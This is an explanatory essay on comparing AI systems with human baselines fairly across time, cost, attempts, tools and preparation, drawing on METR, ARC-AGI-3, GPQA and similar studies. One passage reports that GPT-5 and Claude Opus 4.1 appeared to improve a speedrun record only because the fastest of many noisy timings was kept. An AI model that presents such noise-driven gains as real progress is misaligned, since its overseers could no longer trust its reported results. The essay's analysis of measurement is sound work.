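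This problem nearly disappears if the system is at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties. Only 1% of people do better than the system on each faculty, so at most 10% do better on any of them, and the system matches or beats at least 90% of people on all ten. "Almost anyone" is a fair description of that share. But hardly any human would have such a profile, since it requires being in the top 1% on all ten faculties.

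A stricter test would require the system to equal or beat the sample maximum, the best score anyone got, on every faculty. This would again compare the system with a specialist composite, made up of the best performer on each faculty. The caption to the paper's 99th-percentile figure describes this stricter test, but the text stops at the 99th percentile and notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

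The problem with using the highest score is that it depends on one person, who may have had a lucky day, and on how many people took the test. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the highest score will average about 138 among 100 people, 149 among 1,000, and 158 among 10,000. The 99th percentile of the population is 135 in every case.

The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty, also fails for the best score. Statisticians draw many new samples from the existing scores, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the result varies. No new sample can contain a score above the observed maximum, and about 63% will contain that maximum, so the best score will look far more certain than it is.

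Even the highest score in a sample may not come from a specialist. If one adult in a thousand is a working mathematician, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none. A system could also beat 99% of all adults at mathematics and still lose to every mathematician. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions even from a 99th-percentile profile. So far they have profiled only hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

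### Ordinary people or specialists

One objection to many of these standards is that most people would fail them. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a test that most people fail must be measuring something else, such as expertise. The objection is strongest against definitions that require an AI system to do whatever any human can do, because the best surgeon and the best composer would both fail. On this view, even Competent AGI is too demanding, as is a score of 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The median of a representative sample fits "human-level" better, although few individuals would reach it on all ten faculties.

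Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues the opposite. AI systems can already do things most people can't, such as winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad, but he doesn't find it very interesting that they beat randomly chosen humans. He writes that "we don't hire randomly selected humans to do most jobs", since employers hire people who specialize in them.

Todd is right about hiring, but an employer hires one specialist for a whole job, not a new one for each task. A tax adviser also reassures clients, chases missing receipts and learns new software, and may be mediocre at some of this. The fair comparison for a system meant to replace tax advisers is a typical tax adviser, scored on everything the job involves. Comparing the system with a separate skilled group for each task, as "Levels of AGI" does, would usually set a higher standard than the job requires.

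His argument is much weaker against a claim about general intelligence. An employer may have little use for someone who is passable at everything, but that breadth is what "general" means. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the confusion by using "AGI" for a system that matches a well-educated adult and "Replacement AI" for one that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

A compromise would be to compare the AI system with a median adult who has had a month of training for each task. The system would then get no credit for beating people at a card game whose rules they had never read. But a month of training would hardly help with surgery or tax law, so the compromise works only for skills that people can learn quickly.

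Todd concluded that AI systems were not yet AGI, largely because they were still worse than almost all humans at some things, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days or judging how confident to be in a statement. He would therefore reach the same conclusion whether he compared them with ordinary adults or with specialists.

| Definition | Reference person | Tasks | Rule for passing |
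|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult among those with the skill, a different group for each task | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Match that person on "most" tasks; exact share left open |
| Superhuman general AI (Morris and colleagues) | The best human at each task | The same | Outperform all humans; share of tasks left open |
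| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult, in practice a highly proficient one | Ten abilities, 10 points each | Score 100% |
| Median profile (Burnell and colleagues) | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | Ten faculties | Beat the sample median on all ten |
| Strongest profiles (Burnell and colleagues) | The same sample | The same ten faculties | Reach the 99th percentile on all ten or, more strictly, the sample maximum |
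| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "Humans", not specified further | Economically valuable work | Outperform them at "most" of it |

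## Equal time, attempts and cost

Choosing a person for the comparison doesn't settle how long that person gets for each task. A tax adviser can read the case law if she has a week for a client's problem, but in ten minutes she can only give an opinion. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo includes the time limit in his definition of AGI. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t per task.

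| t | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Looking up a fact, answering questions about a short text |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Supervising a large project, becoming proficient in a new field |
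| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo chose experts because most people have almost no experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or coding means little. The table stops at a year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be split into shorter ones. One commenter objected that learning surgery or higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. That seems a fair exception, because someone who missed the first two years of learning surgery couldn't take over in the third.

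Another commenter pointed out that an expert's one-second answer may rest on months of work. The commenter had spent a month or two on a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and could then answer questions about it immediately. Ngo replied that researching the lidar is a one-month task, and that it would be unfair to quiz an AI system only on what this expert had just studied.

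Ngo also extends the definition to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t, and by superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Even a (t,1)-AGI meets a stricter standard than a t-AGI, since it has to beat any person and not just most experts.

### What both sides get the same amount of

Ngo limits only the experts' time. He does not limit how many copies of the AI system run or for how long, because he expects a system that can do a task to need very little of the world's computing power for it. A system could therefore be a 1-minute AGI even if it spent a week on each question that the experts had one minute to answer. This is a reasonable way to track what AI can do, but it does not compare the system and the experts under equal conditions.

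A tester who wants equal terms can match time, attempts or cost. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours fixing a fault, at $150 an hour, and submits one solution. The tester runs 20 copies of an AI system for an hour each, at $10 per copy, and keeps the best result.

| Resource | Programmer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Working time | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Money | $1,200 | $200 |
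| Attempts | 1 | 20 |
| Actions (commands run) | 300 | 2,000 |

The AI system used less elapsed time and less money than the programmer but more of everything else. The testers could run 120 copies of it for an hour each for the same money as the programmer, but only one copy if attempts had to be equal. The programmer's time can't be divided among 20 copies of her working for 24 minutes each.

Whether a thousand copies of an AI system count as one contestant depends mostly on who picks the answer. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 99.996%. An examiner who gives credit for any correct answer among the thousand is grading a group rather than one contestant. If the system must submit one answer and can't tell good answers from bad ones, its chance stays near 1%.

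A system that can check its own work, for example by running a program against tests, benefits from running several copies because it can choose among their answers. It seems fair to treat the copies as one contestant if they submit a single answer and the budget covers all of them. A limit on elapsed time alone isn't enough, since a thousand copies running at once take no longer than one.

A broad test also needs a rule on whether the time limit applies to each task or to the whole set. The four-hundred-task test might allow 15 minutes per task or 100 hours in total. If fᵢ(t) is a person's expected score on task i after time t, then with m tasks and T hours in total, an equal limit per task gives her an expected total of Σᵢ fᵢ(T/m). A shared limit gives her Σᵢ fᵢ(tᵢ), where she chooses times tᵢ that add up to at most T. If she chooses well, the shared limit can't lower her expected total,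 because she could always give every task the same time.

Suppose the accountant needs 5 minutes for a tax question and 25 for a geometry problem, with no marks for unfinished work. With a limit of 15 minutes per question, she answers only the tax question. With 30 minutes to divide between them, she answers both. An AI system that needs 2 minutes for each scores the same under either limit. But under the shared limit, her score also depends on knowing when to give up. If she starts with a geometry problem she can't solve and spends all 30 minutes on it, she loses the tax marks as well.

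### How the winner changes with the budget

Giving a person and an AI system the same time limit can still favour one of them, because they gain from extra time at different rates. H(b) is the person's score with a time budget b, and A(b) is the AI system's. A crossover is a budget at which the two scores are equal. If the AI system is ahead at two hours and behind at 32, a tester who reports only one limit effectively decides which side scores higher by choosing that limit.

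METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found this pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress on any of them in eight hours. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and scored them on a scale where 0 was the starting solution and 1 was a strong reference solution.

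| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best AI systems scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | Experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Experts scored about twice as high as the best AI system |

For the human result in the last row, METR took the best of several eight-hour attempts, generally by different people, so the result reflects a small group rather than one expert working for 32 hours. The AI system's 32 hours were also split into shorter runs, and METR kept the best one.

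PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, reports a later crossover. The task is to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code and running the experiments. OpenAI's model o1 was ahead of a group of people with machine-learning PhDs in the early hours, but its score soon levelled off, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. After 48 hours, they scored 41.4% on three papers, against 26.6% for o1. The human figure was again the best of several attempts.

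An AI system that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not beat a person on $2,000, even if it is run twice. METR (2026), in a note published in July, explains this with a model based on apple picking, in which AI systems can find only some types of improvement. Suppose an AI system can reach 20 apples and picks them all for $500, while a person can reach the whole tree but needs $50 per apple. The AI system leads until the person has spent $1,000 and also picked 20 apples. Running the AI system again adds nothing, because it has already picked every apple it can reach.

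METR calls the crossover budget, in dollars, the "expenditure horizon". Its test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500 in labour.

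Six AI models then started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final versions again. Training times vary by chance, so anyone who tries many changes and keeps the fastest time will seem to improve. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, and the highest was $3,300.

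The crossover on this task has therefore moved from zero to as much as 22 hours of a person's work at $150 an hour, but it still existed in July 2026. A full run could cost $10,000, and people would have gained about 4% for that money at METR's estimated rate. The comparison is rough, partly because the human figure covers labour, whereas experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most AI runs. METR thought that cheaper runs would not change the horizons dramatically.

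These results can't simply extend the RE-Bench curve, because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements by record 78. They also predate GPT-6 Astra. If a later system kept gaining from extra money as fast as people do, the curves might never cross, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined.

### Why METR's time horizon is not an equal-time contest

METR is better known for another measure, the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for people, and the AI system works to a separate limit. A headline such as "AI can now do eight-hour tasks" can therefore be misread as meaning that the AI system and a person each had eight hours.

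1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours, another needs eight and a third fails, it becomes a four-hour task.
2. The AI system attempts each task several times, within its own limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. METR records success or failure.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))). Here t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

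The time horizon is much shorter if the required success rate is higher. With β = 0.7, for example, a system that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

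AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but the time horizon doesn't account for speed. The horizon also falls with every failure by the AI system, but the person who failed in the example above has no effect on the four hours. If only 40% of professionals finish a certain kind of task, a system that succeeds half the time is more reliable than they are, but the horizon doesn't reflect this.

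METR notes that the method doesn't fully specify what each side may spend. This matters more once AI systems can still improve after they have cost as much as a person, whereas earlier systems stopped improving long before that point. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's statement that few of the tasks require efficient use of a limited resource.

A long horizon is also different from breadth. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people or copies of an AI system could divide them up. By the same reasoning, the test of 400 tasks at 15 minutes each is a 15-minute task done 400 times, though it would take one person 100 hours. An AI system with a horizon much shorter than a day could do well on it, if it had that horizon in all four subjects.

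Horizons vary widely between subjects. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that they were fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour on those tasks, though the ratio may well have shrunk since then. Because t-AGI requires a system to win on most cognitive tasks, a long horizon in software alone can't establish a value of t.

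### Horizons of a working week

By early 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limit of the model's ability. In January METR had doubled the number of tasks in its suite that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31 of 228 (METR, 2026). In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

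METR published an extended version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

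The human times for the longest tasks deserve some caution, because estimates are weaker evidence than measured times. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even on the older suite, METR (2026), in a March analysis of its assumptions, thought that correcting errors in the human times might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

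The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on those. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. METR's chart and Naam's findings could both be right, because METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and everyday work in a research lab often has neither.

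### Equal money

Comparing costs puts a fast AI system running many copies on the same scale as one slow person. It also showed that some early AI results were far more expensive than human work. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation estimated that the strongest version cost about $3,000 per puzzle. A person cost about $5. Equal spending would have bought about 600 human attempts for each puzzle o3 tried, which would have heavily favored people.

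The $5 figure may be too low, depending on which costs are counted. In the later ARC-AGI-3 study, the foundation also paid people for attending. A participant who tried nine games and solved 42% of them cost about $149, or $39 per solved game. Even $39 would have been far below o3's cost per puzzle, though the games are a different test.

AI systems have since become much cheaper than people on many tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that current leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the cost of a person. The bills for running AI have risen sharply as horizons have lengthened, but Redwood Research found that this share had not risen, because the longer tasks would also have cost more to give to people.

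If an AI system costs 3% as much as a person, a task that costs $1,200 to give to a person costs $36 to give to the system. But at the 50% horizon, the system fails half the time. If the client can recognize a failure at no cost and then has to pay a person to do the task, her average cost is $36 + 0.5 × $1,200 = $636, or 53% of the human price. If she also has to pay an expert $600 to check each answer, the average rises to $1,236, which is more than hiring the person from the start.

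Prices also change without any change in ability. If a company halves what it charges for a model, the model wins more contests at equal cost with the same answers. That is appropriate for someone deciding whom to hire, but someone who wants to know which contestant is more capable could fix the budget in working time or actions instead.

### Equal actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores contestants by how many actions they need on each level compared with a human baseline. Thinking time between actions doesn't count, so processing or typing speed doesn't directly affect the score. Counting actions also suits a game without instructions, because every exploratory action adds to the count and a good learner needs fewer of them.

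The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize Foundation found that this rewarded luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without the information needed to choose well, and a wrong guess made the lowest move count impossible to reach. One lucky player could set a standard that equally skilled players couldn't meet. The foundation therefore switched to the median player on each level, which brought the baseline closer to an ordinary player.

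At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a contestant who fell short of the baseline on one level finished below 100%, however far they beat it on the others. Suppose a game has five equally weighted levels, and a contestant is far more efficient than the baseline on four but scores 60% on the fifth. Their average is 92% under the old cap. Under the new one, they score 115% on each of the four levels and average 104%, which is enough for full marks.

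The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. The foundation describes 100% as matching or beating the median human's efficiency on every level, but the new cap lets extra credit on some levels make up for a weak one, so a score of 100% no longer requires this. That seems reasonable for a measure of overall performance, since even a person who is good at a game will sometimes play a level badly.

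### Equal attempts

Retries matter even when an attempt costs almost nothing. Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure how consistently AI models answer easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions.

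The report contrasts two ways of scoring four answers to the same question. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one answer is right, while pass⁴ gives credit only if all four are. If a contestant gets each answer right with probability p, independently, the chance of credit is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ under pass@4 and p⁴ under pass⁴. At p = 0.7, those chances are 99% and 24%.

The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five succeeded at least once in every family of questions, but they succeeded every time in only 80.5–92.4% of families. The average was 85.8%, which means a top model failed at least once in about 19 of the 136 families. Across all 18 models, the gap between the "at least once" and "every time" scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it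 than with text.

These scores don't show that people are more consistent. Kelly and colleagues wanted tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much weaker standard than getting them right every time. A person who randomly gets 3% of easy questions wrong would also answer four in a row correctly only 89% of the time. The selection also works against AI systems. At least one of five AI models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and the exam launched with a public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that the leading models fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

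Testers can't fully equalize attempts, because a person remembers the question. Four fresh runs of a model are independent, but a person's second try at the same puzzle benefits from the first or repeats its mistake. Using related questions partly solves this, since the person has to work out each answer anew. For the accountant and the AI system, the testers could spread four versions of each tax question across the exam and count how many sets of four each gets entirely right.

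## Equal tools, information and preparation

Even with equal time and tools, the two sides may not be taking the same test. Suppose the accountant and the AI system each get 100 hours for the four hundred tasks, along with a web browser, a calculator and a program that runs Python code. The AI system can write a short script to check every figure in a tax return. The accountant has never programmed, so she can use only the browser and calculator.

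A tester who promises "equal tools" could mean any of these:

- external aids, such as a search engine, a calculator or another AI system
- instructions and examples, including what the contestants know about the marking
- the form in which the task arrives and the form the answer must take
- preparation, meaning what each side learned before the test began

A study can match one of these exactly and still leave the two sides far apart on another.

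### When a memory test becomes a search test

Psychologists usually restrict the tools people can use in a test so that the score reflects one ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If an AI system can search the internet during the test, its score mostly reflects how well it searches. Testers could switch off search, but then they would be measuring a system that few people use.

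Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how a system works inside and its parts may be impossible to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model seems more intelligent with a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

One proposed minimum rule for a human baseline is that people get the same tools that the testers expect the AI system to use. This prevents the most obvious unfairness, such as comparing a person working from memory with a system that has a search engine. But the rule doesn't ensure that people can use those tools, and it leaves out tools that people normally rely on and AI systems don't.

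Here are some invented scores on the tax questions.

| Tools that both sides get | Accountant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 70% |
| Python | 75% | 85% |
| The accountant's usual tax software | 90% | 72% |

Both sides have the same tools in every row, but the AI system wins when they include Python and loses when they don't. A tester could avoid deciding the winner through the choice of tools by letting each side choose its own within a common budget and publishing the list.

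Published comparisons often leave out the conditions people worked under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires any report that includes a human baseline to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. Its reasoning is that people without enough time, suitable tools or a good reason to try may score artificially low, which makes the AI model look more dangerous than it is.

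### What web access did for non-experts

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions described in its full title as "Google-proof", shows that a tool can be of little help without expertise. Experts answered questions in their own subject, and skilled people from other subjects tried the same questions with web access and ample time. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%.

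Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the non-experts' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, while the experts knew about 53%. Even with web access, the non-experts remained far behind the experts. A search returns pages about a chemical reaction, but it takes training to know which reaction to look up and whether a page answers the question. Measuring how much the web helped would require a similar group of non-experts without it.

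The wider gap mentioned earlier, 81.2% against 21.9%, is for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis also lists the 65% and 34% figures with that subset, but they appear to come from a larger set of questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Unrestricted web access in a new study would now include chatbots this accurate. A non-expert could paste each question into one and would probably beat the experts without understanding the questions.

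### Instructions and the form of the task

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to giving people and AI systems the same instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation showed both the same introductory text, told both which actions were available, and told neither who was running the test. The foundation describes the information as identical, but people play the games on a screen, while a model receives each frame as text, with numbers in place of coloured squares.

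*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on these games depend mainly on perception rather than planning. *VISTA* (2026) describes a visual harness for interactive tasks, including ARC-AGI-3. If perception is the main obstacle, a low score may partly mean that the model misread the board. Most people would presumably do badly too if they had to play from a page of digits. With ordinary prose, the model has the advantage. Burnell and colleagues regard a model's direct access to text as an "easier" version of reading, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image.

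Researchers sometimes change the instructions to suit the model. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) gave models nearly the same instructions that people had received in an earlier study, but replaced the final sentence, "Please answer as quickly as possible", with a list of the answer options. Dropping the request for speed was sensible, since it means little to a model, but only the people had a reason to rush.

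The rules for answers can also help or hurt a model. In the same experiments, the listed option that the model rated most probable counted as its answer, so it couldn't lose marks for using the wrong format. On GPQA Diamond, however, Epoch AI gave no points for an answer unless it was in the required format, such as "Answer: B", though most examiners would accept a circled letter from a person. A model could therefore score lower than random guessing.

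Examples are harder to equalize, because people learn from every question they see. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) compared people with models given no worked examples. To match this condition, each person answered only one test question and took the qualification questions afterwards. The paper calls this design "perhaps even contrived", since participants in cognitive experiments often get practice trials first.

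Knowing how the work will be scored can also help. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times an expert baseline. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts weren't tested without that information, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

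### Which ARC-AGI-3 score is the fair one

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of what it could remember between moves. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so in a long game the harness has to resend whatever the model should remember before each move.

The harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol's official score sent back past moves and brief notes, but discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI, this meant Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. These settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, and Sol wrote about one sixth as much text with them.

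ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model choose notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form the testers can't read, and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
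| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times as fast in the Provider Adapter harness and used 49% less text.

The foundation gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. The harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This is a good argument for comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's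 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%.

A harness can also contain its designers' solutions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill at the known game presumably came from the people who built the harness.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. His objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9%, because preserved reasoning and compaction are both documented features of OpenAI's service.

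For a comparison with a person, 99.9% seems the fairer figure, because a person remembers why she made her last move. With the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and must rely on what it wrote down. The human testers kept their memories but had no scratch pad. The match is still imperfect with the Provider Adapter harness, because Astra's record of its own reasoning may be more exact than a person's memory.

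A code interpreter would be much harder to justify. In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation attributes the results of this test to the model and its tools together, since the people the foundation tested had no code interpreter.

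Action counts are also a less fair comparison when the AI system can run code. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, an AI agent called SARBLOH wrote search programs in Python and then carried out whole sequences of moves at once. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, and on those levels its median action count was 0.77 times the human baseline. A program can try thousands of moves in a simulation of the game without adding to the action count, whereas a person can plan only a few moves at a time without acting.

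### Whether the person may use an AI assistant

For a programmer in 2026, an AI assistant may be as ordinary a tool as a search engine. Banning it would make her less representative of the programmers clients hire, but allowing it would mean that her score partly reflects the assistant's work.

Testers could measure the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. Suppose a programmer scores 60 alone, the AI system scores 70 alone, and the programmer scores 68 with its help. The AI system does better than she does unaided. Using it raises her score by 8 points, but a client would still get better work from the AI system alone. If she scored 80 with its help, the client should hire her and pay for the AI system too.

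If the person can use the AI system being tested, she could submit its answers unchanged and tie with it on average. The system can beat her only if she makes its answers worse or runs out of time. A tie is therefore very weak evidence of what she can do on her own.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports almost this comparison. Human and AI participants had to build AI agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices against contracts. A simulated client described the job broadly and gave details only when asked. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared their scores with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 alone.

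| Agent to build | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 99, 99 | 72 |
| Customer call records | 45, 74 | 64 |
| Compliance review | 43, 66 | 35 |
| Slides | 43, 64 | 70 |
| Airline customer service | 56, 68 | 61 |
| Questions about customer data | 51, 70 | 65 |
| Bank customer service | 9, 21 | 9 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that neither side was consistently ahead. Across all seven tasks, the people averaged 57.7 and Opus 4.8 alone averaged 53.7. Nearly all of the people's lead comes from invoice checking, where the model's three attempts varied widely. Without that task, the averages are 50.8 and 50.7.

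The people obtained 83% of the requirements from the simulated client, while Opus 4.8 obtained 59% and the best model, Opus 5, obtained 65%. Asking a client the right questions is a large part of such a job, but on these tasks the people's additional information didn't produce consistently better agents.

The tools weren't quite equal. The people worked in Claude Code, while Opus 4.8 ran in the researchers' own harness. On a stricter measure that takes the lowest score from three attempts, Opus 5 scored 44.7% in that harness with the setting used for the human comparison, and 59.1% in Claude Code. Some of the people's advantage may therefore have come from Claude Code. Nobody attempted the tasks without AI help, so the study can't show what the people would have scored on their own.

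The same distinction matters for RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. If the experts there used AI assistants, then people working with AI held the lead at the longer time limits, and unaided experts might have done worse.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found a useful compromise by giving both sides an AI assistant for coding but barring the 24 human experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Contestants described experiments in words, and the same coding agent, built on Opus 4.8, carried them out for everyone. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Neither side wrote any code, so the coding tool was about as useful to one as to the other.

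At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and both the experts and the models had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the experts to reach the same score. The model's own thinking didn't count towards the computing limit, but its runs cost about $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The human baseline took the best expert attempt on each task, so Opus 5.5 beat a composite of specialists rather than one person.

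An unaided human baseline suits a claim that an AI system has matched human abilities, but for deciding whether to keep a person on the job, it is better to use a baseline of people working with an AI assistant. This assisted baseline rises whenever the assistant improves, even if the people learn nothing new, so researchers have to name the assistant and its version.

### What each side learned beforehand

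No test can equalize what the AI system and the person learned before it. Developers train language models on trillions of words of text. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23,000 years to read one trillion. But a person has years of experience with objects and other people, which a model learns about mostly from descriptions and recordings.

One way to equalize preparation is to choose tasks nobody has seen before, as ARC-AGI-3 does. This works less well once developers know what kind of task to expect. Claude Opus 5 raised the record on the benchmark from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026, and it was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that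 it used the actual games.

Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games, offer some support for this. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. But it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

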